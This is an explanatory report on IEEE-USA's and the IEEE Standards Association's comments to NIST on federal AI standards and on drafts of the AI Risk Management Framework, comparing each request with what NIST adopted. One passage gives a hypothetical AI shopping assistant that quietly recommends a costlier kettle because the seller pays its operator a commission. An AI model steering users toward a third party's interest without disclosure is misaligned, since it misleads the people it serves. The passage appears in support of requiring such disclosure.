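# IEEE-USA's comments to NIST on AI standards and the AI Risk Management Framework

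## Who wrote to NIST, and how NIST wrote its framework

IEEE-USA is the part of the engineering society IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers) that speaks for its US members on public policy. In 2019 it wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, about the role federal agencies should play in technical standards for artificial intelligence (AI). In 2022 it wrote again, jointly with the IEEE Standards Association (IEEE SA), to comment on the first draft of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI systems. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it.

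Thomas Coughlin, then president of IEEE-USA, signed the earlier letter, IEEE-USA's *NIST RFI* (2019), and wrote that the organization represented about 200,000 engineers, scientists and allied professionals living and working in the United States. Deborah Cooper, then president, signed IEEE-USA's *Response to the AI Risk Management Framework* (2022) and gave the number as about 150,000 IEEE members. Neither president explained the difference, and the figures may not count the same people, since the descriptions differ. Both figures cover the people IEEE-USA represents, not just those who helped write the comments.

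IEEE SA develops technical standards through an open process in which participants from many countries reach agreement. These are usually called voluntary consensus standards, and they bind no one unless a law, a contract or a purchaser requires them. When the IEEE Standards Association (2021) wrote to NIST on its own, it said it had more than 1,500 active standards and attributed its recommendations to "a broad group of global experts". Unlike IEEE-USA, an American professional body with a policy role, IEEE SA is an international standards developer with its own standards to recommend. In its part of the 2022 letter, it repeatedly pointed NIST to IEEE 7000-2021, its standard on handling ethical concerns during system design.

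As a non-regulatory agency, NIST cannot license or fine a company for how it uses AI, and it intends the AI RMF for voluntary use. Agencies generally have to answer significant comments on binding regulations but have no such duty for voluntary guidance, so NIST could adopt, adapt or ignore IEEE-USA's suggestions without giving a reason.

Such a letter can have influence because NIST relies on people outside government who know the technology. NIST asked for comments, and it wrote in its 2019 questions that the federal approach to standards "emphasizes private sector leadership". The finished framework was also likely to reach many organizations. IEEE-USA expected those with no AI procedures of their own to adopt or adapt it, and expected customers and governments to treat adoption as a sign that an organization took the effects of its systems seriously. If IEEE-USA was right, a sentence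 that an engineer persuades NIST to include may shape practice in many firms.

### From an executive order to version 1.0

In February 2019, an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI required a plan for federal engagement in AI standards. On 1 May, NIST published a request for information (RFI), a public notice in which an agency asks for written answers before it drafts a document. Coughlin's letter of 28 May answered this RFI, and NIST finished the plan in August. NIST (2021) later described the AI RMF as another part of its response to the order.

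In the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, Congress directed NIST to write the framework. NIST began the public work on 29 July 2021 with a second RFI, in which NIST (2021) promised a "consensus-driven, open, and collaborative process" with workshops as well as written comments. Nextgov's *NIST Prioritizes External Input in Development of AI Risk Management Framework* (2021) gave the aim as building public trust in AI. Comments were first due on 19 August, three weeks after the RFI. After stakeholders asked for more time, NIST extended the deadline to 15 September in a further notice, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021). IEEE SA used the extension, dating its response 13 September.

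NIST held a workshop in October and then released a concept paper, a short outline of the framework it had in mind, on 14 December (NIST, 2021). It took comments on the paper until 25 January 2022. NIST released the initial draft on 17 March 2022, with comments due by 29 April, and said it would incorporate the feedback into a second draft that summer or fall. Cooper sent the joint letter on 26 April.

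NIST had released the second draft by late August, when the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society told its members about it in *NIST Seeks Comments on Risks in Design, Development, Use, and Evaluation* (2022). A companion draft playbook suggested actions for organizations applying the framework. Insights Association's *NIST Proposes a Risk Management Approach for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reported that the playbook initially covered only two of the framework's four functions and that comments on both documents were due by 29 September. NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) lists the public input the agency had received by then: three workshops, comments on the concept paper and two drafts, and responses to the RFI.

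The first part of the published framework deals with how to think about AI risk and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system. The second part, which NIST calls the Core, consists of four functions:

- Under **Govern**, an organization sets the policies, responsibilities and working culture within which it handles AI risk.
- Under **Map**, it establishes what a given system is for, where and on whom it will operate, and what could go wrong.
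- Under **Measure**, it tests and tracks the risks it has identified, with numbers where it can and with qualitative judgment where it cannot.
- Under **Manage**, it decides which risks to treat first, commits people and money to treating them, and follows the results.

Govern applies to everything an organization does about AI risk, while the other three functions can apply to a single system at a particular stage of its life cycle. NIST divides each function into categories and subcategories, and commenters often directed their requests at one of these. For example, IEEE-USA directed one request at the third and fourth categories of Map.

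### The letters on record

The known submissions through 2023 are few. The joint letter takes two rows below because it has two authors.

| Date | What it answered | Author | Signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2019 | RFI on a federal plan for AI standards | IEEE-USA | Thomas Coughlin, president of IEEE-USA |
| 13 September 2021 | RFI on the AI RMF | IEEE SA | Kristin Little, senior manager for public affairs at IEEE SA |
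| 26 April 2022 | Initial draft of the AI RMF (Attachment A) | IEEE-USA | Deborah Cooper, president of IEEE-USA |
| 26 April 2022 | Initial draft of the AI RMF (Attachment B) | IEEE SA | Cooper, in the covering letter |

The 2022 letter went out on IEEE-USA's letterhead, signed by IEEE-USA's president, but it contains comments from both IEEE-USA and IEEE SA. NIST's *Comments on the 1st Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), which has about 90 entries, lists it only as "IEEE". IEEE-USA's own contribution is Attachment A, which has five numbered comments on two pages. IEEE SA wrote Attachment B, which is several times as long. It answers most of NIST's consultation questions and then comments on the draft by page and line.

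NIST's 2019 list, *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards*, has Coughlin's letter under IEEE-USA and a submission made one day later by James Schoening under "IEEE Work Study Centers". NIST did not attribute Schoening's submission to IEEE-USA, so it does not belong with the letters in the table.

No IEEE-USA letter on the 2021 RFI is known, and neither IEEE-USA nor IEEE SA has a known submission on the concept paper, though a letter from either round may yet turn up. The evidence on the second draft is firmer, since NIST's *Comments on the 2nd Draft of AI Risk Management Framework* has some 75 entries and neither body is among them. The next entry under the name "IEEE" is dated 23 January 2024, about a year after version 1.0 was released. It appears in the list NIST compiled for a later request, about its duties under an executive order on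 safe and trustworthy AI.

People could also reach NIST through its workshops. Jeanna Matthews, a computer scientist at Clarkson University with roles in both IEEE and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), sat on a panel at NIST's workshop of 29–31 March 2022, four weeks before the joint letter. In *Building the NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, Matthews published the panel's reading list, which includes IEEE-USA's AI policy committee and several of the IEEE standards that the letter later recommended. She also contributed to ACM's submission, *Comments on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework December 2021 Concept Paper*, which Baeza-Yates, Chen and colleagues (2022) prepared for ACM's US policy committee. NIST could therefore have encountered an idea from people involved in IEEE in a panel discussion, in another society's comments or in the joint letter.

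### How to judge whether NIST took up a comment

In its announcements, NIST refers to feedback in general and does not tie particular changes to particular commenters. Judging whether a letter had an effect therefore requires comparing texts to see whether the wording changed after the letter arrived, whether the change matches what the letter asked for or only touches the same subject, and whether other commenters asked for the same thing.

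When NIST released the initial draft of its framework on 17 March 2022, it announced that it was preparing a companion guide. In April, IEEE SA told NIST that a companion document on risk management practices would be useful, and in August NIST published one, the playbook. Because IEEE SA was endorsing an existing plan, the playbook is not evidence that IEEE SA influenced NIST, although the comment may have affected what went into it.

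The same doubt applies to references to IEEE's standards. According to Inside Privacy's *NIST Releases Draft AI Risk Management Framework for Public Comment* (2022), NIST published questions for commenters with the initial draft, and one already named IEEE's standards among those the framework might align with. A later mention of IEEE in a NIST text could have come from the agency's own reading, the March workshop or the letter.

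The date of a change also affects how strongly it suggests that a comment influenced NIST. For the joint April letter, the best comparison is between the March and August 2022 drafts, because NIST had received the first round of comments by then but not the second. The case for crediting the letter is weaker for wording that first appeared in January 2023, after about 75 more submissions, none of them from IEEE-USA or IEEE SA. The concept paper and the initial draft are the nearest texts to compare with IEEE SA's 2021 response.

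Even if a change fits a comment's timing and wording, other commenters may have asked for it too. The first round had about 90 entries, so many requests must have overlapped. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association of technology companies, had commented on the RFI, the concept paper and the initial draft, and it told NIST that it was happy to see some of its earlier feedback in the second draft. This is some evidence that comments changed the text, but ITI was judging its own success and, like any reader, could see only that the draft matched some of its requests. The strongest evidence of influence would be an unusual request, made by one or a few commenters, that appears in the next draft in nearly the same words.

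Rejection is easier to establish, because if a request is missing from version 1.0, NIST did not adopt it there, whatever its reasons. However, NIST moved some material into the playbook and a separate roadmap of future work, so a request missing from the framework may appear in one of those.

### The framework in late 2026

Version 1.0 is still the version to compare the letters with, but it will not be the last. NIST has added to it without replacing it, notably with a profile for generative AI in July 2024. A profile applies the framework to one technology or sector. On 7 April 2026, NIST released a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure. The profile proposed in *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) is to cover AI in information technology, operational technology and industrial control systems, and to point operators to specific risk management practices.

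NIST is revising the framework, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, and in August 2026 the agency's AI resource center still described the new version as in progress. The revision is partly political, because the White House told NIST in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Removing the references to climate change is in tension with IEEE SA's 2022 request that environmental sustainability become a tenet of the framework.

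On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Dickey notes in *AI by any other name* that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By the next day, NIST's general page on AI, which dates from 2017, was titled *Super intelligence*. It is not yet clear whether the AI RMF will also be renamed.

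## The 2019 advice on a federal plan for AI standards

IEEE-USA's letter of May 2019 dealt mostly with how federal agencies should help write and use AI standards, and less with what the standards should contain. NIST's request in the Federal Register (2019) listed 18 topics in three groups: standards and related tools existing or under way, how the United States could lead in AI standards, and where federal agencies should put their effort. IEEE-USA (2019) answered the last group topic by topic and the first in general terms. It gave no separate answers on US leadership, although leadership was the theme of the executive order that led to the plan.

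### The projects IEEE-USA listed

IEEE-USA supplied a table of 17 standards projects, all of them still in development at IEEE SA. Two concerned medical AI, and one concerned federated learning, a way of training a shared model on data held by separate owners. The other 14, numbered P7000 to P7013, belonged to a series that IEEE began in 2016 on the ethical questions AI raises. (The P marks an unfinished project.)

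P7000 describes a process for design teams to look for possible ethical problems at the start of a project and revisit them at each stage of development. P7001 defines levels of transparency that someone outside the team can test. It also suggests ways to improve transparency, such as securely storing a system's sensor readings and internal states, as a flight recorder does. P7003 gives developers methods for showing how they dealt with "negative bias" in an algorithm, which covers unlawful discrimination and unjustified harm to groups the law does not protect. P7009 provides ways to measure and certify how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong.

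No agency could yet have required any of these in a contract. For P7001 and P7009, a buyer could check properties of the system itself, but for P7000 the buyer would have to check how people worked while designing it.

### Private standards with an active government

IEEE-USA assumed that most standards would come from outside government, and it saw a use for three kinds of group: formal standards bodies, such as IEEE SA, to provide stability; consortia and alliances to cope with rapid change; and open-source projects, whose code anyone may inspect and improve, to bring in the wider community. It wanted these groups to work together more effectively and standards processes to be nimble enough to keep up with AI. It gave no examples of this division of labor working. IEEE's own record suggests that speed is hard to achieve, since the IEEE 7000 series began in 2016 and its standard on ethical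 design, IEEE 7000, came out in 2021.

IEEE-USA argued that because no single organization controls the US standards system, the federal government should help guide it and make sure it meets the public's needs. This was consistent with IEEE-USA's letter of October 2018, which warned against overregulating private innovation and suggested that NIST lead an interagency panel on AI. The letter is reproduced in NITRD's *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018), a collection of comments sent to the federal program that coordinates computing research.

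In 2019 IEEE-USA asked federal agencies to assign highly qualified staff to standards work and to form interagency groups that would collaborate with bodies such as IEEE SA. It proposed that the Small Business Administration invite smaller companies that the process normally leaves out. It also proposed that civil rights and civil society groups help develop standards for AI used by courts and law enforcement, where errors can deprive people of their privacy, liberty or lives. IEEE-USA expected economists, ethicists, lawyers and community representatives to take part as well, and said newcomers to standards work would need training and mentoring.

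IEEE-USA also asked the government to supply things that private standards groups may struggle to produce on their own: public data sets for developing and testing AI systems, metrics that a non-specialist could understand, and annual evaluations of whether products met the levels set in standards. Because realistic test data may contain personal information, it asked agencies to find ways to protect privacy while keeping the data usable.

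### Whether purchasing rules leave a standard voluntary

In the last item of the letter, IEEE-USA called for federal and state agencies to adopt purchasing policies that favored products and services consistent with NIST standards or similar industry standards.

A 1995 law and the Office of Management and Budget circular *Federal Participation in the Development and Use of Voluntary Consensus Standards* already required agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in purchasing and regulation instead of standards the government writes for itself. Agencies are exempt when using them would be unlawful or impractical. The requirement governs which standard an agency uses when it needs one, but agencies still decide what capabilities to buy. IEEE-USA's request went further because it would give a conforming AI product an advantage over a competing product that did not conform.

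IEEE 1680, an earlier standard that sets environmental criteria for personal computers, shows what such a preference can do. A registry called EPEAT lists products that meet the criteria. A rule notice in the Federal Register (2007) linked IEEE 1680 to the duty to use voluntary standards. In January 2007 President Bush had ordered agencies to choose EPEAT-registered products for at least 95 percent of their electronics purchases wherever an EPEAT standard existed, according to an archived government page, *Electronic Product Environmental Assessment Tool (EPEAT)*. The 95 percent rule was still in force in January 2021, according to an Environmental Protection Agency page with the same title.

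The sales figures do not show how much the rule mattered. According to EPA's *Evaluation of the Environmentally Preferable Purchasing Program* (2013), federal purchases of registered products rose from about 970,000 units in 2008 to 2.9 million in 2009. In 2010 they fell by about a third, excluding monitors, for which there were no figures. The evaluators suspected that stimulus spending explained the 2009 increase. They had no data on unregistered computers, so they could not calculate what share of federal purchases complied.

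The reaction to a later order is more telling, because the people who knew EPEAT best evidently thought it depended heavily on federal buyers. In March 2015 President Obama issued an order on sustainable purchasing that left out the explicit preference for EPEAT. *Federal government sticks with EPEAT after all* (Paben, 2015) reported that the program's supporters feared the standard would weaken or die out. Officials then reassured them.

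A purchasing preference leaves a standard legally voluntary, since a company can ignore the standard and sell to someone else. But a 95 percent rule is close to compulsory for a company that depends on government contracts. IEEE-USA asked for something milder. A policy that only favors conforming products might give them a small advantage in bid scoring, and its effect would depend on the size of that advantage and on how much of a company's revenue came from government. Such a policy would work better for standards like P7009, where a buyer can ask for a test result, than for P7000, where the buyer would need evidence of how the designers worked.

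Who writes the standards also matters more if purchasing rules rely on them, because public spending would then depend on a text agreed in a private body. This strengthens IEEE-USA's case for including civil rights groups.

### Trustworthy adoption, and the example of TREC

IEEE-USA wanted AI standards to fit "a coherent, well-articulated framework of principles", and it wanted standards and certification to put those principles into practice. Certification means checking that a product, process or person meets stated requirements. IEEE-USA did not name the principles or say who should do the certifying.

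IEEE-USA noted that most AI products are socio-technical, meaning that their results depend on the people using them as well as on the software. It wanted the government to consider standards for operators too where life, liberty or health is at stake. Its examples were health workers who interpret the output of diagnostic AI and people in the legal system who use AI to assess the risk of reoffending or to help establish facts. Some operator standards might fall outside agencies' existing duty to use voluntary standards, because OMB's definition of a standard excludes professional standards of personal conduct. A standard for operating procedures would fit the definition more easily.

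IEEE-USA cited the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST has sponsored since 1992, as a model for the annual evaluations. In TREC, research groups try their search methods on shared tasks and carefully built data sets, so that the results are comparable. Two of the measures are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that the search retrieves. If a collection holds 1,000 relevant documents and a search returns 1,200 documents, of which 900 are relevant, the search has a precision of 75 percent and a recall of 90 percent.

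TREC's Legal Track dealt with discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. If a search has low recall, the other side never sees some of the evidence it is entitled to. IEEE-USA credited the Legal Track with giving courts the data they needed to approve AI-assisted document search, though it cited no rulings.

The TREC example supports independent testing better than it supports standards. By IEEE-USA's own account, TREC is not a standards project, and the courts gained confidence from published results. IEEE-USA wanted to add a pass mark. NIST would pay for yearly tests of whether products reached the levels in a standard, and would report the results to the public as well as to researchers. Such tests would be harder to design for qualities like fairness than for document search, because people disagree about what counts as a correct answer on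 fairness.

### What NIST's plan took from the letter

NIST released a draft plan on 2 July 2019 and submitted the final version, *U.S. Leadership in AI*, on 9 August. The table compares the final version with the letter's main requests.

| IEEE-USA's request in May | NIST's plan in August | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies assign qualified staff to standards work | Trained federal staff with a career path, and a coordinator to share agencies' needs | Met, though OMB's circular already called for participation |
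| Civil rights and civil society groups take part | A "seat at the table" for all who want one; no mention of civil rights groups | Partly met |
| Public data sets and understandable metrics | Recommendations for both | Met |
| NIST funds yearly evaluations against standards | More benchmarking, with no yearly schedule | Partly met |
| Purchasing policies favor conforming products | Flexibility in choosing standards for purchasing | Not met |
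| A framework of principles, applied through certification | Agreement on principles as a first step; no recommendation on certification | Partly met |
| Standards for AI operators in medicine and law | A footnote on designing AI in those fields to draw on human judgment | Not met |
| Engagement with bodies that have mature AI projects | Engagement, with no standards body singled out | Partly met |
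| Workforce modeling with federal labor and census statisticians | Nothing | Not met |

Most of the matches between the letter and the plan are weak evidence of influence. NIST received 97 comments on its request, and its *Draft Outline for the AI Standards Federal Engagement Plan* (2019) is dated 24 May, four days before the letter. The plan describes TREC as a successful benchmark program, but TREC is NIST's own conference, and the plan does not mention its Legal Track.

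The wording is better evidence in a few places. IEEE-USA called for "readily understandable" metrics, and NIST used the same phrase for the metrics it recommended in the July public draft of *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019). IEEE-USA also listed economists, ethicists, legal professionals and policy-makers among the people standards work should include. NIST named the same four groups in the draft, in a slightly different order, and kept them in the August version.

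Between the July draft and the August final plan, NIST moved away from IEEE-USA on some points. The draft called for agencies to "lead" benchmarking efforts, but the final plan has them only "spur" those efforts. NIST also deleted a phrase saying that people should have a seat at the table "regardless of resources", which was close to IEEE-USA's concern for small firms and civil society. The law firm Wiley's newsletter, *NIST's Plan for Federal AI Standards Points to Industry Involvement* (2019), described industry engagement as a centerpiece of the final plan. NIST moved closer to IEEE-USA on principles, adding a statement that standards flow from them. It made this change after a second round of comments, so the May letter is a less likely cause.

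The clearest borrowing from the letter was a box in the July draft titled "Wanted: Nimble, Multi-Channel Standards Development". It consisted of two quotations, one on formal bodies, consortia and open source and the other on the need for nimble processes. In *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards*, Ponikvar (2019), a reviewer at the Department of Homeland Security, proposed that NIST remove the quotation marks and credit IEEE in a footnote.

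NIST did both. The final plan includes the box, retitled "Nimble, Multi-Path Standards Development", with the text almost unchanged. The edit presented a commenter's opinion as NIST's own guidance. Only one other commenter, the Center for Data Innovation, had its own box, and NIST left that one in quotation marks. NIST credits "IEEE" in the footnotes, so a reader would not learn that the words came from IEEE's US policy arm.

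On 19 July, the last day for comments on the draft, IEEE's *Comment Template for Draft Plan for Federal Engagement in Developing Technical Standards* (2019) proposed two changes, one of which was to add seven newly approved projects to the plan's appendix of AI standards. They covered human augmentation (four projects), digital services suited to children's ages, verification of autonomous systems, and AI that imitates empathy. All seven are in the final appendix, but five have different numbers from those IEEE sent. The age-appropriate services project, for example, changed from P2809 to P2089. NIST also listed a project on visual experience that was in neither IEEE submission, so it must have had another source for part of the list.

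NIST did not adopt IEEE's other change, which was to add the use of AI in real-time systems to a footnote on the governance of information technology. IEEE had cited DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software, and ISO 26262, a road vehicle safety standard. NIST instead cut the footnote to a single example, the international governance standard it had cited in July.

NIST also changed how it treated the P7000 series in the body of the plan. In July it had cited P7000 and P7002 as examples of standards on ethical considerations and privacy, respectively. In August it replaced P7002 with standards from international bodies. It kept P7000 but in a table it had retitled "Non-technical standards to inform policy decisions", although IEEE-USA had presented the whole series as technical standards. NIST doubted that there was yet enough scientific and technical basis to put ethical provisions into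 standards, even though the text box it took from IEEE-USA called for openness to ethical design "from the onset".

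## What makes an AI system trustworthy: the comments of 2021 and 2022

In July 2021, NIST asked for information about its planned framework and proposed eight characteristics of trustworthy AI: accuracy, explainability and interpretability, reliability, privacy, robustness, safety, security, and the mitigation of harmful bias. It also named three principles (transparency, fairness and accountability) and asked what was missing from either list. IEEE SA replied in September that an AI system might have all eight characteristics "and still not deserve our trust".

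### Why a full list may not be enough

IEEE SA thought part of the problem was that people use the word "trust" in different ways. Some writers mean a score that machines use to decide whether to accept or isolate other devices. Some mean the confidence people should have in AI that has earned it, and others want the public to trust AI regardless of where it leads. IEEE SA also thought that developers judge trustworthiness too narrowly, by how well a system does its intended task. It mentioned systems that had learned to identify race from X-rays, although that was not their task. A hospital that checked only such a system's diagnoses might never discover this.

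IEEE SA's main example was facial recognition. A system that accurately identifies people of every race and has transparent algorithms could satisfy all three of NIST's principles, yet a small minority could still use it to control everyone else. Its good qualities would add to the danger, since a system that failed to recognize half the population would be less effective for controlling people.

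A list of system properties arguably cannot be expected to deal with politics or with the faults of whoever runs the system, and IEEE SA wanted to widen the list for that reason. It proposed four additions. The first was human dignity, which it defined as the worth people have because they can reason, judge and choose for themselves. Coercion, manipulation, deception and loss of autonomy all undermine it. The second was that someone be legally responsible for a system at every stage of its life, whether a designer, programmer, manufacturer, operator or owner. The third was power, meaning whether possession of a system significantly disempowers a population. The fourth was the trustworthiness of the organization that controls the system and its data, judged by the system's stated purpose and by how its use might change.

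IEEE SA's response mentions dignity and legal responsibility in six of its eleven answers, though IEEE SA copied much of the text from one answer to the next. It mentions power and the trustworthiness of the controlling organization in only one. The organization's trustworthiness would also be a hard criterion to apply, because organizations use NIST's framework to assess themselves, and an untrustworthy one is unlikely to say so. IEEE SA mentioned its own ethics certification program elsewhere in the response but did not connect it with this problem.

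### The three classes of the initial draft

A month later, NIST built on the responses in a short paper, *Taxonomy of AI Risk* (2021). One aim was to clarify the distinction between characteristics and principles, which commenters evidently found hard to apply. IEEE SA had proposed dignity and legal responsibility as both. In the initial draft of the framework, released in March 2022, NIST sorted the properties into three classes.

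| Class in the initial draft | What NIST put in it | Where it went in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical characteristics | Accuracy, reliability, robustness, resilience or security | "Valid and reliable"; "secure and resilient" |
| Socio-technical characteristics | Explainability, interpretability, privacy, safety, managing bias | "Explainable and interpretable"; "privacy-enhanced"; "safe"; bias joined fairness |
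| Guiding principles | Fairness, accountability, transparency | "Fair – with harmful bias managed"; "accountable and transparent" |

Technical characteristics were those that designers and developers control directly and can measure by standard criteria. Socio-technical characteristics concerned how people use and perceive a system. NIST wrote that these need significant human input and "cannot yet be measured through an automated process". The guiding principles were broader social norms and values.

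The categories overlapped, with transparency appearing both in NIST's description of the socio-technical class and among the principles. Under fairness, NIST wrote that even when a system satisfies the usual measures, "sometimes the harm of a system is in its existence". This is close to IEEE SA's point about facial recognition, but critics of surveillance technology had often made the same point, so the sentence is weak evidence that NIST took the idea from IEEE SA. NIST removed the sentence before version 1.0.

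### IEEE SA's objections

In Attachment B of IEEE-USA's April 2022 letter, IEEE SA argued that privacy is a societal value and belongs in the class of guiding principles. In 2021, it had already grouped privacy with the ethical concerns and called safety, security and reliability "subsidiary" to them. The wording of NIST's draft helped the argument, since it described privacy as norms and practices that protect values such as autonomy and dignity. Avanade, a technology consultancy, made a related complaint about the draft, that privacy is an outcome people expect from a system and not a characteristic of the system.

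Making privacy a guiding principle, however, might have ranked it higher but led organizations to test it less. Under the Measure function, NIST's list of properties that organizations should measure included privacy, safety and bias but none of the three guiding principles.

IEEE SA also asked NIST to delete the statement that automated processes cannot yet measure socio-technical characteristics. It gave safety as a counterexample, which it considered highly observable, measurable and controllable, including by automated processes. NIST's draft supports this, because it recommended simulation and real-time monitoring for safety, and software can do much of both. People still have to decide how safe is safe enough, as NIST noted in the sentence after the disputed statement, on choosing metrics and thresholds. IEEE SA did not ask to change that sentence.

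IEEE SA also wanted NIST to define controllability, observability and technical measurability. For details, it pointed to the annexes of its standard on ethical design, IEEE 7000-2021. Roughly, the terms refer to whether the people managing a risk can act on the part of the system it comes from, see the risk, and measure it. IEEE SA reasoned that control depends on observation and measurement.

This matters most where several systems work together. A hospital, for example, might run one company's diagnostic model on another company's records software and be unable to inspect or change either. IEEE SA, citing its standard, said that an organization can better account for ethical values in design when it can observe and control the component systems.

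IEEE SA also asked NIST to include legal, social and environmental aspects in the socio-technical class. NIST had written about managing risks that arise "in social contexts", and IEEE SA proposed "social, environmental and legal contexts" instead.

### Whose goals a system serves

IEEE-USA made its own addition to the list in Attachment A, under the heading "Conflicts of Interest". It was concerned about systems that supplement or replace people's own decisions. As these systems become more capable, people may rely on them without knowing that the output serves objectives contrary to theirs. IEEE-USA asked NIST to add guidance, among the socio-technical characteristics or the principles, on making clear whether a system is aligned with the goals of its user or a third party.

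Suppose a shopper asks an AI assistant for a good, inexpensive kettle. A $30 kettle would do, but the assistant recommends one for $45 because the seller pays the assistant's operator a commission. Everything the assistant says about the kettle is true, and it could do well on accuracy, reliability, privacy and bias, but the shopper would still spend an extra $15 without knowing why. Under IEEE-USA's request, the operator could still take the commission but would have to disclose it, and the shopper could then decide how far to rely on the advice.

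NIST's definition of transparency included design decisions, so a strict reading might already cover the commission. But a company could publish a good deal about its model without mentioning who pays for the recommendations, which made a specific request reasonable.

GovAI, a nonprofit research organization based in Oxford, also commented on the initial draft and recommended a new guiding principle on alignment with human values. IEEE-USA's request overlaps with this one but is narrower, and an auditor can more easily check whether a seller pays for recommendations than whether a system respects human values.

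NIST did not include such guidance in version 1.0. The phrase "conflicts of interest" appears there once, in a passage on how independent review can improve testing, so it concerns the people who assess a system, not those who profit from it. NIST does ask organizations to document a system's intended purposes and their own goals for the technology. It comes closest to IEEE-USA's request when it says that explainable and interpretable systems help end users understand a system's purposes. But it does not specifically ask the operator to tell the shopper about the commission. Under the Manage function, organizations determine whether a system achieves its intended purposes, and an assistant built to earn commissions could easily do so.

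### The seven characteristics in version 1.0

NIST dropped the three classes in its second draft, released on 18 August 2022. Researchers at UC Berkeley commended the change the following month and called the earlier split confusing. The timing suggests that IEEE SA's April letter may have influenced the change, but IEEE SA had asked NIST to move and add items within the classes, not to abolish them.

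Version 1.0 has a single list of seven characteristics, all of which NIST describes as socio-technical. This made some of IEEE SA's objections moot, though NIST had not accepted them. Privacy could not move to the guiding principles, because that class no longer existed. It became "privacy-enhanced", which describes a system rather than a value. Each of the seven characteristics has a subcategory under Measure, so organizations are now to examine fairness, accountability and transparency alongside the rest.

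NIST also removed the statement about automated measurement, as IEEE SA wanted, though the statement had served to contrast two classes and had no purpose once they were gone. NIST's subcategory on safety mentions real-time monitoring and response times when a system fails, which are the kind of measurements IEEE SA had in mind.

Version 1.0 does not use the words "controllability" or "observability." NIST partly addresses both ideas by saying that organizations should monitor systems in operation and be able to shut them down. These practices were already in the initial draft, so they are not a response to the letter. NIST later added a provision that organizations document any characteristics they will not or cannot measure. It kept the phrase about "social contexts" without the legal and environmental additions, but it covers legal requirements and environmental impact in subcategories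 elsewhere.

NIST's statement in version 1.0 that addressing the characteristics individually "will not ensure AI system trustworthiness" resembles IEEE SA's 2021 argument, but NIST's reasoning is different. NIST is mainly concerned with tradeoffs, such as the accuracy an organization may lose by protecting privacy when data are sparse, and it regards trustworthiness as only as strong as the weakest characteristics. Its examples of undesirable systems, such as a secure but unfair one and an accurate but opaque one, all lack a characteristic on the list. The facial recognition system in IEEE SA's argument could have every characteristic on the list, at least if fairness means working equally well for people of every race.

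The four additions that IEEE SA proposed in 2021 left little trace:

- NIST mentions dignity once, as something that privacy helps to safeguard. The initial draft had a similar mention. NIST does not take up manipulation or deception as threats to dignity.
- On responsibility, NIST asks executives to take responsibility for decisions about AI risk and says that everyone involved in a system shares responsibility for making it trustworthy. It does not require that someone be legally responsible at every stage. The initial draft was firmer in one respect, since it said that operators and their organizations should be "answerable and held accountable" for outcomes.
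- NIST does not discuss the power that a system gives its owner. An organization might still notice the problem under the Map function, which covers impacts on society, and NIST counts threats to civil liberties among the possible harms.
- An organization's own trustworthiness comes up once, in a subcategory on retiring AI systems without damaging it.

The omission of legal responsibility is the easiest to understand, because a voluntary framework cannot make anyone liable and NIST wanted this one to work under any country's laws. Those reasons do not explain why the framework also leaves out power and whose goals a system serves, since an organization could examine both voluntarily, as it would any other risk.

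### IEEE standards and ISO standards

In the fifth question published with the initial draft, NIST asked whether the framework aligned with standards such as those of IEEE or of SC 42, an AI committee run jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Attachment B contains no answer to this question. This looks like a missed opportunity for a standards developer, although eight of IEEE SA's 28 comments on specific passages cite IEEE 7000-2021.

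That standard, the finished version of P7000, is meant for organizations of any size. A design team identifies the stakeholders' ethical values, analyzes the risks to those values in the setting where people will use the system, and derives the system's requirements from the results. IEEE SA wanted NIST to reflect this process in the Map function, where the draft said organizations should elicit requirements from "relevant stakeholders". NIST kept the step in version 1.0 but changed the phrase to "relevant AI actors" and did not mention ethical values there.

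Version 1.0 cites seven ISO or ISO/IEC documents and no IEEE standard. NIST relied most on ISO/IEC TS 5723, taking its definitions of reliability, accuracy, robustness and safety and adapting its definition of resilience. It took its definition of validation from ISO 9000 and its definition of risk management from ISO 31000, and it used ISO Guide 73 for risk tolerance and residual risk. It used definitions from ISO 26000 and ISO/IEC TR 24368 in a passage on social and professional responsibility. NIST adapted its definition of an AI system partly from ISO/IEC 22989.

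The type of document may explain some of this, since NIST mostly used standards as sources of definitions and IEEE 7000 mainly describes a process. But IEEE SA had also pointed to material in the standard on controllability and observability, and NIST did not use that either. For its future work, NIST (2023) described alignment with international standards as a top priority, and all six examples it quoted from its roadmap are ISO/IEC projects or standards. IEEE SA also develops its standards internationally, so that priority alone does not explain why NIST chose ISO/IEC examples.

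IEEE did better in NIST's Playbook, whose pages on the *Measure* and *Govern* functions cite IEEE 1012 at least four times. In April 2022, IEEE-USA, not IEEE SA, had recommended this standard on checking systems, software and hardware. The Measure page also cites a conference paper about IEEE 7010, a standard on human well-being that IEEE SA had recommended in 2021, and a paper on evidence of trustworthiness that Jeanna Matthews and two co-authors wrote for IEEE-USA in September 2022. IEEE 7000 is not among the references for the first six subcategories of Govern or the first five of Measure. The references are suggestions for further reading, so an organization could carry out the Playbook's actions without reading any of them.

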